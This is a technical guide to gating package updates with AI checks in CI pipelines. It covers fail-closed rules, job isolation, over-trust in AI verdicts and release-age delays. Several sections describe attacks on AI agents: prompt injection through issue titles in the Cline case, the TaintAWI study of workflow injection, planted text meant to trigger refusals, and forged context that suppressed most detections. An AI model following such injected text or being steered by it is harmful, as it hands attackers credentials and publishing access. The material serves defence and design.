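| Malformed answer | The program can't parse it, or fields are missing | Retry once with the same input | Treat it as a refusal |
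| Refusal | The answer is a refusal or breaks off | Run static rules and a model with a different filter | Ask a person, whatever the second model finds |
| Unsupported file type | The archive contains a file without a verdict | Compare its hash with the last approved version | Run a sandbox, then ask a person |
| Code fetched at run time | The code or the sandbox log contains a download | Fetch and check the file, and record its hash | Block the package |
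| Unchecked transitive dependency | The lockfile lists a package without a verdict | Check it as a separate package | Hold the whole update |

The gate can reasonably retry a check when the failure has nothing to do with the package, as in an outage. A second malformed answer is more suspicious because the file itself may be causing the problem, as heavily commented scripts did in Cloudflare's test. The gate should never retry after an alarm.

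Static rules are the best next step for a file that the model can't read or refuses to read, because text written to sway a model has no effect on them. Socket writes that pattern searches, measurements of randomness and deobfuscation still worked on the June samples. Cohen names three signals that needed no model: an install script in a package that supposedly contained only type definitions, a line that executed a huge obfuscated string, and an unexpected dependency on Bun. A lookup in a list of known malware is the simplest rule, and it works on files of any size.

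If static rules find something, the gate can block the package without waiting for the model. If they find nothing, the gate's decision should depend on why the model returned no verdict. If the file was too large, a clean static scan and a clean sandbox run may be enough, because size is weak evidence of malice. If the model refused, those clean results are not enough, because someone may have planted text in the package to trigger the refusal.

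Some refusals will be false alarms. A filter might react to a legitimate package about pathogens or to a security tool that contains malware samples. A person can usually recognise a false alarm quickly by finding the passage and comparing it with the package's purpose. If a package for formatting dates contains text about weapons, the gate should block it even if a second model classifies it as clean.

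### What failing closed costs

The gate holds a larger share of updates when the check has more files to read. If each update contains *n* new or changed files, and each file has a probability *u* of going unread, the gate holds a share of 1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup> of updates.

A team that takes in 10,000 updates a year handles about 192 a week. In the full CASHEWS test, about 3% of the original files went unread, and about 0.1% after preprocessing with the fallback. If the same rates applied to the team's updates, the gate would hold this many each week:

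| New or changed files per update | 3% of files unread | 0.1% of files unread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 27 | 1 |
| 20 | 88 | 4 |

The calculation treats the files as independent. Large files probably cluster in the same packages, so the true numbers of held updates should be lower. With five files per update and 15 minutes per review, the team would spend almost seven hours a week reviewing 27 held updates, but 15 minutes if only one were held. Holding only one requires the team to accept partly read files. If it doesn't, CASHEWS leaves 2.3% of the files unread, and the number of held updates falls only from 27 to 21.

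If the check accidentally leaves 3% of files unread, failing closed is hard to justify by those accidents alone. If one update in 10,000 is malicious, the team receives about one malicious update a year. With five files per update, the check has a 14% chance of leaving at least one unread, so failing closed would require about 1,400 reviews a year to prevent at most one malicious installation every seven years. But the June samples suggest that attackers try to make their files unreadable on purpose. If they succeed, a gate that fails open may install every malicious update the team receives.

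It is better to increase the share of files the model reads until the reviews are affordable than to let unread files through. The cheapest way is to store a verdict for each file and each extracted module, so that the model reads only what has changed since the last release.

A held update doesn't have to stop a build. The project can keep using the versions in its lockfile, which already have verdicts, while someone reviews the new one. The build stops only if it needs a package the project has never used or a change that exists only in the new version. Security fixes are the difficult case because waiting leaves a known flaw open, so they should be reviewed first. If a fix can't wait, a named person can release that exact file and record why.

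The pressure to switch off the gate will be greatest when an outage at the model provider leaves every new package without a verdict. Stored verdicts keep existing builds running during the outage.

Packages with large bundles cause a more lasting problem, since the gate may hold every release and someone will eventually suggest an exemption. Exempting the package by name would also exempt any version published by someone who takes over the maintainer's account. The team should exempt only reviewed files, identified by hash, so that a changed file is checked again.

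## Keeping the AI check from becoming a way into the pipeline

An AI check can do harm even if the gate blocks the malicious package. If the model behind the check can run commands, read credentials or write to the repository, text in the package may get it to do so for the attacker while it is still reading.

An attacker can gain more from an agent with a shell than from a model that receives one request and returns a label, because the model has no tools to misuse. A team can easily end up with an agent that has a shell if it builds the check by giving a ready-made coding agent a prompt about packages.

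### How untrusted text becomes an action

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of flaw agentic workflow injection. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, a workflow is the file that defines a pipeline, and an action is a ready-made component that many workflows can share.

The flaw takes two forms. In the prompt-to-agent form, a stranger's text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, and the agent follows the instructions in that text. In the prompt-to-script form, the model only writes an answer, but a later step in the pipeline acts on that answer without checking it.

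The researchers first examined 1,033 actions, most of which GitHub's marketplace lists as AI-assisted. Of these, 160 were agents with tools, 572 made plain calls to a model, and 301 did not use a language model. A workflow could supply the prompt for 453 of the actions, and 371 passed the model's answer to later steps. Only 21 had a setting that restricts who can start them.

They then built TaintAWI, a program that looks for the flaw in workflow files without running them:

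1. For each action, it records which inputs go into a prompt, which outputs come from the model and which settings limit who can start it.
2. It turns the workflow file into a graph of how data moves between steps and jobs.
3. It marks every value that an outsider can write, such as the title of an issue or the description of a pull request, as tainted.
4. It follows the tainted values through the graph. If one reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, TaintAWI records a prompt-to-agent flaw. It also treats whatever a model writes after reading tainted text as tainted. If that output reaches a command that changes something, TaintAWI records a prompt-to-script flaw.
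5. It discards the paths that an outsider can't trigger, for example because only maintainers can start the workflow. A sentence in the prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions doesn't count as protection.

Among 13,392 workflows, 881 had a path from untrusted text to a prompt or a sensitive step. Effective restrictions blocked 362 of these, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. After reviewing those by hand, the researchers judged 496 to be exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows, and 343 of these flaws were previously unknown. The count is based on how the workflows are built, so it doesn't measure how often a current model would follow the injected text. The maintainers who responded had accepted or fixed 24 of 26 cases.

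Taking away the model's tools would not have removed most of these flaws. The prompt-to-script form appeared in 419 of the 496 cases (some had both forms), and 393 cases involved GitHub's ai-inference action, which only returns text. One of GitHub's templates, for summarising new issues, pasted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so part of the answer could run as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows TaintAWI reported were copies of the old version.

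The TaintAWI tool treats GitHub text such as issues, comments and commit messages as untrusted, but not the contents of a package that the workflow downloads from a registry. A clean report is therefore little evidence that an AI package check is protected against malicious text in a package. Restricting who can start the check also doesn't help much, because a trusted update bot often starts it even when a stranger wrote the text that the model reads.

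### Cline: an agent that shared a cache with the release job

Cline is an AI coding agent whose command-line version is available on npm. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted each new GitHub issue. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. An issue title with the right instructions could therefore have made Claude run an attacker's code on the runner.

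The workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change any code. However, it shared a build cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases, and both used the same cache key for their installed packages (Willison, 2026). An attacker who controlled the first workflow could replace the cached packages with malicious ones. The nightly job, which had access to the publishing credentials, would then load them. Khan (2026) adds in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials gave the same access as the ones for ordinary releases.

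Khan had found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February, then removed the workflow within half an hour. While replacing Cline's credentials, the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page the team used to check its work showed no active tokens.

On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the package. The only changes were a new version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. The release stayed up for about eight hours. The same person could have published a credential stealer instead.

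It isn't certain that the token leaked through the agent. Rizwan writes that an attacker could have used the route through the cache, and the security company SafeDep writes in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. But Rizwan credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which makes the cache route the most likely one.

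Either way, the flaw shows that read-only access to the code isn't enough, because a job with that access may still be able to write to a cache or other storage that a job with more permissions later reads. In May 2026, the TanStack attackers used a cache in the same way without an AI agent. Cline has since removed the AI workflow, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and ruled out shell access for any future automation of this kind.

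### Trivy: a scanner that stole the credentials around it

The Trivy attackers replaced the scanner itself, so they did not need to manipulate a model's output. Trivy is an open-source tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. It isn't an AI check, but like one, it runs automatically in pipelines, and teams trust it because it is a security tool.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup and stole a privileged token. The team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to change 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. A tag is a label, such as 0.34.2, that a project can move to different code. Workflows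 that referred to the component by one of the changed tags ran the attackers' code without any change to their own files.

This code searched the runner's memory and more than 50 file locations for credentials, sent off what it found, and then ran the real scan, so the job finished with its usual output. The poisoned tags of trivy-action stayed in place for about 12 hours, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The attackers also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, which was available for about three hours, and two malicious container images on 22 March.

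LiteLLM, a Python library for calling many different language models, was apparently one of the projects that ran a compromised copy. According to its maintainers, Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), attackers uploaded the malicious version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and version 1.82.8 soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, and they were deleted by 16:00 UTC. Both versions carried a credential stealer, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Version 1.82.8 also included a Python startup file, the same kind that the agent-framework attackers used in November.

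The maintainers believe the credentials were stolen through their security scan, and they give three causes: every step of the pipeline ran in a shared environment, the publishing passwords were stored there permanently as environment variables, and the pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version. The attackers then uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI, so the changes never appeared in the project's source code.

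Pinning the version would have kept out this release of Trivy. Moving the scan to an environment without publishing credentials matters more, because it would have protected those credentials from any malicious version of the scanner. LiteLLM now plans to run its tests, scans and releases in separate environments.

The case also shows that an AI check can itself bring malware into the pipeline, because the check's own program needs a library to call the model, and LiteLLM is an obvious choice. A check that had installed version 1.82.8 would have started the stealer before examining its first package.

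### A change must not be able to edit its own gate

Between 10 and 12 November 2026, attackers targeted workflow files with malicious commits to 8,093 public repositories, according to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub*, a Russian news report on research by the security company Aikido. In 7,309 of these repositories, they altered an existing workflow instead of adding a new one. The altered workflows searched the runner and connected cloud accounts for credentials. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens, including some that GitHub had issued to an app of the hosting company Fly.io.

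Not every malicious commit led to a theft. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the payload ran in more than 1,800 repositories. The attackers often restored the original files, in one project after about 50 seconds, so a team has to check its history of commits and workflow runs, not just the current state of its repository, to tell whether it was a victim.

Zorz also reports that the attackers forged passing status checks to get past branch protection, the rules that a change must satisfy before it is merged into an important branch. An AI check commonly reports its result as one of these statuses. If the rules accept a passing status from anyone with a suitable token, an attacker who has one can forge the AI check's result without having to deceive the model.

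Even without a stolen token, an attacker may be able to weaken the check through a pull request. With GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests, the pipeline uses the proposed version of the workflow file, so the attacker could delete the check, raise its threshold or add a package to its list of exceptions in the same change that installs the malware. GitHub's pull_request_target trigger uses the main project's workflow file instead, but it can also give the job secrets and write access. Datadog Security Labs advises avoiding it where possible and never using it to run code from the pull request.

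A team can separate the gate from the changes it judges with a few rules:

- Keep the workflow, prompt, threshold, list of exceptions and scanner version in a separate repository, which the project's developers and bots can't edit. Required approval for changes to these files is weaker, because a thief may have the account of someone who can approve them.
- Accept a passing status only from the gate's own account or app.
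- Reject an automatic dependency update that changes anything other than the dependency list and the lockfile.
- If possible, enforce the decision in a proxy that the runner can't bypass, because an edited workflow can't change the proxy's rules.

These rules protect the gate but not the credentials a workflow already has. An attacker who can edit a release workflow can steal its secrets without installing a package, so the team also has to limit who can change workflow files and which branches can use the release credentials.

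### Separate jobs for reading, judging and acting

It is safest to assume that an attacker may take complete control of the job that reads the package. That job should therefore hold nothing worth stealing and be able to change only its own verdict.

| Job | What it reads | What it may hold | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The lockfile and the registry | No credentials, or read access to a private registry | The unopened archive and its hash |
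| Analyse | The package's contents | No secrets and no write access | A verdict in a fixed format |
| Decide | The verdict, the hash and the team's rules | Permission to release or block a package | The decision |

1. The fetch job downloads the archive without executing anything in it. On PyPI it should take the file directly from the registry, because even pip's download command can run code from a source package to find out what the package depends on. The job calculates the archive's hash and compares it with the lockfile. Unpacking belongs in the next job, with limits on size and a rule against files that would land outside the target folder.

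2. The analysis job runs on a fresh machine that the pipeline deletes afterwards. It has no repository token, no cloud account and no cache in common with other jobs. An agent gets tools for reading and searching files, but no shell. If it has to decrypt or run something, as CHASE does, that happens in a sandbox without network access. The agent also shouldn't start in the package's own folder, because coding agents often load instructions and settings from the folder they start in, and here the publisher would have written them.

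3. Only a verdict in a fixed format leaves the analysis job. It can be one of three words (malicious, clean or no verdict), with a score and a few reason codes from a list. A program rejects any other answer and records "no verdict". The model may write an explanation for human reviewers, but no later step should put that text into a command or give it to another agent with tools.

4. The decision job applies the team's rules. It contains no model and never opens the package. It takes the package's hash from the fetch job, not from the model's answer. Wang and colleagues found an example of what can go wrong otherwise in Google's sample workflow for sorting issues. The workflow checked the labels that the model chose but not the issue number, so text in one issue could change the labels of another. In a package check, the same mistake would let one package obtain an approval for a different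 one.

5. The team pins every part of the check by its full hash, including the actions, the container image and the libraries that call the model. A version number or tag isn't sufficient, as the Trivy case shows. The hash also has to cover what each part loads in turn. According to GitHub's advisory, workflows that had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 9 April 2025 got a safe copy of it, but that copy then loaded a second component by its tag, and the tag was poisoned.

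The second step is difficult in practice because a hosted model requires a key, which is itself a secret. A small relay outside the job can hold the key, forward requests to the model and refuse all other traffic. The analysis job then needs no network connection except to the relay. A simpler solution is a key that works only for this model and has a low spending limit. An attacker who stole it could run up a small bill but couldn't publish a package.

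Private source code can also leak. An agent that checks a package against what the application does may be given the whole repository, and if it has network access, it could send the code elsewhere. A short description of why the project needs the package is usually enough and reveals much less.

Stored verdicts need the same separation as the build cache in the Cline case. If the analysis job can write to the store, an attacker who controls the job can record a clean verdict for a package that the team hasn't checked yet, so only the decision job should have write access. When the model reads several new packages together to find an attack split between them, text in one package could affect the verdict on the others. For that reason, the joint reading should be able to add alarms but never cancel them.

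The decision job often starts automatically after the analysis job and may have more permissions. Aikido Security recommends that a workflow started this way check the original event before doing anything privileged, and stop if that event was a pull request rather than a maintainer's push. A gate for pull requests can't stop at that point, because it has to respond to them. Instead, it can limit the decision job to reporting a status or releasing a file in the proxy, and leave deployment and publishing to workflows that the check can't start.

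GitHub recommends replacing stored passwords with short-lived tokens that a job requests when it needs them. Cline has made this change for npm, and LiteLLM is doing the same for PyPI. These tokens are of little use to a thief who finds them days later. But malware running inside the publishing job can request a token and use it immediately, as happened in the TanStack attack. The publishing job must therefore still never run anything that the analysis job could have altered.

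A team can test most of this separation without a model or malware by temporarily replacing the agent with a script that tries to read a secret, push a commit, write to the shared cache, contact an outside address and return a verdict for the wrong hash. Each attempt should fail. If one succeeds, a package that gains control of the agent could do the same, whatever warnings the prompt contains.

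## How much authority an AI verdict should have

After the analysis job returns a verdict, the decision job can show it to a reviewer, stop the update, ask a person to examine the update, or install the package without any further check. The consequences of a wrong verdict differ greatly across these four actions, even if the model and its error rates are the same.

### Four policies for the same update

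Suppose an update bot proposes a new version of the date library and the AI check reads it. In the table below, "other conditions" could mean a rule-based scan, a waiting period or a person's approval.

| Policy | After the verdict "malicious" | After the verdict "clean" | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A reviewer sees the warning and decides | A reviewer sees the approval and decides | The reviewer may read less carefully and let the malware in | A few minutes of reading, and less attention to the next warning |
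| Power to block | The gate stops the update | The other conditions still apply | The other conditions have to stop the malware | A harmless update, perhaps a security fix, stays out until somebody overrides the block |
| Power to send to a person | A person examines the update | The other conditions still apply | The other conditions have to stop the malware | One review |
| Power to approve alone | The update goes through the ordinary review | The gate installs the package | The malware runs, with nothing left to stop it | One ordinary review, which the team had hoped to avoid |

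A team can accidentally give an AI check the power to approve updates. If the gate has no other conditions, every update that the model doesn't flag goes straight to the runner, even if the team only meant the check to block suspicious ones.

The rates assumed earlier (a 20% miss rate, a 1% false-alarm rate and one malicious update among 10,000 a year) produce about 100 false alarms a year, which take 25 hours to review at 15 minutes each. If the model can approve updates alone, one malicious update gets through every five years on average. If the model can block updates but not approve them alone, and other conditions stop half of the malware it misses, the average falls to one every ten years. Sending alarms to a person works equally well if that person recognises the true ones. If the model only advises, the result depends on how the reviewer uses the advice.

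### How people use the advice

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people nine small Python pull requests each, with reviews by GPT-4o. For three, participants saw only the model's recommendation to accept or reject. For another three, they also saw its reasons, and for the last three, they saw the recommendation, the reasons and explanations attached to the relevant lines.

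Average trust rose from 3.41 out of 5 with the bare recommendation to 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with full explanations. Only the difference between the lowest and highest was statistically significant. The recommendations were the same at every level, so people trusted the system more even though it was no more accurate. Participants followed the AI most often, in 89% of their decisions, when they saw reasons but no line-by-line explanations. This figure includes correct recommendations, so it doesn't measure over-trust directly. Only about half the participants were professional developers, and a shuffling error distributed the tasks unevenly.

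*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which researchers manipulated ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code, such as the outdated hash function MD5. Developers often trusted these suggestions without checking them properly, although security guidelines reduced the problem.

AI advice can also direct attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers with AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an industrial study, developers marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved, which shows that they acted on the advice but not that it was right.

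None of these studies dealt with dependency updates. Over-trust could be worse there, because the reviewer has to open the package to check anything.

More warnings are unlikely to solve the problem. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that repeated warnings lose their effect and suggests making developers justify a decision before they accept the AI's suggestion. A review tool could ask for a decision and a reason before it displays the verdict. Developers may dislike this. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar who tried two review tools generally preferred the one that showed the AI's review at the start to the one that answered on request.

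### How models use other tools' reports

Many checks give the model a static analyser's findings along with the code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when those findings are wrong. They built an analyser for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function, the conditions that protect each one and any missing protection. They then gave models pairs of functions, one with a known security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. They changed only the analyser's notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing one as missing (a false alarm). The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

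False assurances were more harmful than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flaws in 83 functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms on functions whose flaws had been fixed raised its share of correct verdicts from 67% to 79%, apparently because it searched the code for the supposedly missing check, which was there. It disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms, but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances.

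Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven new models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

The models could often have caught the false assurances. When deepseek-chat had to verify each note in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Giving these results to the auditing model raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. For another model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify initially raised detection by 18 points, but on other functions the gain was only 7 points and no longer statistically significant.

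These effects may differ in size for package checks, because the notes were artificial, the flaws were accidental, and all the models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. They are still worth guarding against. The gate should count a scanner's clean report separately and keep it out of the model's prompt. The model can receive the scanner's alarms and explain them, but it shouldn't be able to cancel them, because deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings in the verification test.

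Vaguer context can also change a verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different statements about its author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier scan. Each statement had a reassuring and an alarming version. The table shows by how many percentage points the alarming version raised the share of flawed C and C++ functions that four of the models detected.

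| Model | Author: junior developer instead of senior security engineer | Purpose: avoid breaches instead of avoiding delays | Earlier scan: "vulnerable" instead of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6 | 35.0 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | 21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 19.9 | 4.3 |

The author's title had little effect on the three commercial models, but the stated purpose affected all of them. False alarms rose and fell almost exactly as much as detection, so the statements changed how readily a model flagged code without changing how well it told flawed code from sound code.

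In this study, reminding the model that false alarms delay the pipeline lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. A team that wants fewer false alarms is safer keeping the prompt neutral and adjusting the threshold, whose effect it can measure. Shahriar and colleagues also forged reassuring context in a simulated review tool, which suppressed up to 97% of the detections. Telling the models to ignore the context didn't stop the attack.

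### What a second model adds

A team might require two models to approve each update. If each model misses 20% of malicious updates and their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so two approvals lower the odds that an update is malicious about 25-fold. If they miss the same updates, both miss 20%, so the second model adds nothing and two approvals lower the odds only about 5-fold.

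Two models that check the same package are unlikely to make fully independent errors. They are trained on much of the same public code, and in a pipeline they often receive the same prompt and the same shortened files. If the payload is in a file that the pipeline never sends them, both models miss it. An attacker who revises a package until one model approves it may also have found a version that gets past others.

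Relying on a single vendor could increase the overlap in what AI checks miss. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) reports that review bots from the same provider already do most of the reviewing for some coding agents, which may reinforce that provider's blind spots.

The closest available measurement compares a model with people. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that was later confirmed. They chose the sample so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those that people had missed. Both people and the AI missed 18% of all the bugs, compared with the 14% expected if their errors had been independent.

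These were ordinary bugs, and the ones people missed may have been harder to find. But difficulty is one reason two reviewers miss the same things, and a carefully disguised package is difficult for any model to catch.

In the same study, using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while a prompt that encouraged wider exploration improved it by 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost.

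A team can use its own test set to measure how often two models miss the same malicious packages. Suppose each model misses 12 of 60 samples. If their errors were independent, they would share two or three misses. If they share eight, the second model catches only four of the 12 packages that the first missed, and the joint miss rate is 13%. Neither model should see the other's verdict, because an earlier verdict can sway the later one. A rule-based scanner or a sandbox is more likely than a second model to miss different packages, because it uses different evidence.

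### When one agent chooses and approves a package

In February 2026, a commit added the malicious package @validate-sdk/v2 to an autonomous trading agent. Infosecurity Magazine, citing research by ReversingLabs, reported that Claude Opus co-authored the commit. The package was disguised as a validation tool but stole secrets and gave the attackers access to cryptocurrency wallets. It was part of the PromptMink campaign, which ReversingLabs attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. The company tracked more than 60 packages and 300 versions in the campaign over seven months.

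The co-author label shows only that the model took part in the commit. The model may have chosen the package, or a developer may have asked for it.

An agent that chooses a package because its description fits the task has already relied on the publisher's claims. A review by the same agent in the same session is hardly a check on that choice. The agent's reasons for choosing the package are still in the context window and can affect the verdict, like the reassuring statements in the study by Shahriar and colleagues.

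The pattern is easy to recognise in a pull request because the same agent proposes and approves a new package name. The gate can prevent this by barring the account that proposes a dependency from approving it, and by running the AI check in a new session that receives the package's files but not the agent's reasons.

Having a person approve every new package an agent proposes is usually practical. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new library. The share was 2.8% in Python projects, so 1,000 Python pull requests would require about 28 reviews, plus reviews of any transitive dependencies.

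### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, a technique called slopsquatting. Models often repeat the same invented names, so attackers can predict which ones to register.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 576,000 code samples. In that study, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

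Djire and colleagues asked eight small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to recommend packages for 4,000 programming tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The share of invented package names ranged from 16% for Mistral 7B to 48% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers counted modules from a language's standard library as real, although registries don't list them. Without this correction, the Python rates would have been up to 9.4 percentage points too high.

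These rates are weak evidence about the large models behind most coding agents, because in the three families where the researchers tested two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 points lower.

Looking up related packages in the registry and adding them to the prompt was the most effective defence on average, lowering the rate from 30% to 18%. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, so a team using npm should test such a lookup before relying on it. When the prompt told the model to install a made-up package, 47 to 93% of the names in the answers did not exist, depending on the model and language.

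A gate can look up every name in the registry before installation, but this works only until an attacker registers the name. The lookup then succeeds and the package looks like any other new one, so the gate should never treat a package's existence as evidence that it is safe. Whoever approves a new package should find its name in an independent source, such as an established project's documentation, and not just in the agent's answer.

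### The case for more automation

People rarely read the code of their dependencies, so the alternative to AI approval is often a person approving updates without reading them. Reviewing 10,000 updates a year at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a full-time job. Coding agents add to the workload. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* mentions a developer whose agents produced 164 pull requests in three days. An AI check that reads every update may stop more malware than a person who doesn't read them.

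Automated checks are also fast and improving. Elastic's monitor flagged the compromised axios release on the night it appeared, and scanners can examine new versions within minutes. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the best model caught 47.7% of the bugs in February 2026 and 71.9% in July. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project.

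*Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of practitioners on a related task, managing known vulnerabilities. Of those surveyed, 80% treated AI output as a recommendation that a person must review, and only 6% automated decisions with minimal oversight.

The case for automation justifies running the check on every update and letting it stop an installation immediately, but it is a much weaker reason to let a clean verdict waive the other conditions, because most of those can be automated too.

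### Testing the rule

A reasonable rule is that an AI verdict may block an update or send it to a person, but may not approve it alone. Whether another condition is worth keeping after a clean verdict depends on its cost. It pays for itself if:

cost per update < share of updates that are malicious × miss rate × share of the missed malware that the condition stops × loss from one incident

The table assumes that the condition stops half of the malware the model misses and that 15 minutes of a developer's time costs $20. The miss rate is 20% unless stated otherwise.

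| Condition and update | Cost per update | Worth keeping if an incident costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan of an ordinary update | $0.01 | $1,000 |
| Human review of an ordinary update | $20 | $2 million |
| Human review of an ordinary update, if attackers always deceive the model | $20 | $400,000 |
| Human review of a package with a 1% chance of being malicious | $20 | $20,000 |

Automatic conditions that take little effort to run are worth keeping for almost any team, which is the main argument against letting the model approve alone. By the same calculation, the rule doesn't require a person to read every update. Human time is better used on new packages, changes of maintainer and other cases with well above average risk.

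An isolated test runner, with no credentials and no network access, is the best candidate for an exception. A malicious package could do little harm there, so a team might let the model approve packages for that runner alone, with the isolation replacing the other conditions. The approval shouldn't carry over to the release job, because the finished application would contain the package.

The AI's power to block packages should also be limited. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the team in the example would have 19 false alarms a week, and reviewers might start to override them out of habit. A higher threshold for blocking would reduce false alarms but miss more malicious packages. A team can more easily accept those misses if a clean verdict doesn't approve a package by itself.

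## Safeguards that work when the verdict is wrong

When the AI check misses malware, other safeguards have to stop it. Some apply before installation: a release-age delay, a provenance check, an internal mirror and a lockfile. The rest limit what the package's code can do on the runner.

### Waiting before an update

Under a release-age delay, a team installs a package version only after it has been public for a set time, such as seven days. This gives registries and security companies time to find malware and remove it. Malware they remove within that time never reaches the team, even if it would have passed the team's AI check.

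Malicious releases stay available for anything from minutes to years. The Tensorlake and agent-framework releases were gone within an hour. The table adds releases that stayed up longer, with details from Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026), ITPro and Clubic's *MALFEX*.

| Malicious release | How long it was available | Gets past a one-day delay | Gets past a seven-day delay |
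|---|---|---|---|
| dforge-mcp 0.2.21, September 2026 | Latest version for 36 minutes | No | No |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | About 40 minutes until quarantine | No | No |
| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | About 8 hours | No | No |
| MemTensor's npm and PyPI packages, September 2026 | At most 5 days | Possibly | No |
| Ten npm packages with lookalike names | More than 4 months | Yes | Yes |
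| MALFEX campaign, since August 2023 | Three packages still available in October 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Without a delay, a project that checks for updates once a day, at a random time, has a 33% chance of picking up a release that stays available for 8 hours and a 2.5% chance of picking up one that stays available for 36 minutes. A one-day delay reduces both chances to zero. The MemTensor case is a reason to wait longer than a day.

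These cases are too few and too selectively reported to show what share of malware a delay stops. A team could estimate that share by comparing upload dates with malware advisory dates, but the estimate would be too high because undiscovered malware has no advisory.

In the earlier example, a check with a 20% miss rate let through one malicious update every five years on average. If registries removed 90% of those updates within seven days, the average would be one every 50 years. The real gain is probably smaller, because code that looks harmless to the team's model may also look harmless to the scanners that should find it.

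The MALFEX campaign shows how long malware can go unnoticed. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers have published eight malicious packages since August 2023. One of them, function-flag, accounts for more than 90% of the downloads. The package draws text as ASCII art. When installed, it runs an example in a font called "Bloody", which activates a hidden function that downloads and starts a Windows program.

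The security company Checkmarx reported the campaign on 5 October 2026. When its researchers last checked, function-flag and a package that installs it as a dependency were still on npm and had no advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database. For a third package, the advisory covered only two of the four malicious versions. Neither a delay before installation nor a lookup in a list of known malware stops such packages.

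### Setting the delay

Most package managers now support a delay, but they use different names and units for it. The table draws on npm's *Config* and Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* documentation, and on summaries from JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* and the software company Pareto Security.

| Tool | Setting | Value for seven days |
|---|---|---|
| npm 11.10 or newer | min-release-age | 7 |
| pnpm 10.16 or newer | minimumReleaseAge | 10080 (minutes) |
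| Yarn 4, recent versions | npmMinimalAgeGate | 10080 (minutes) |
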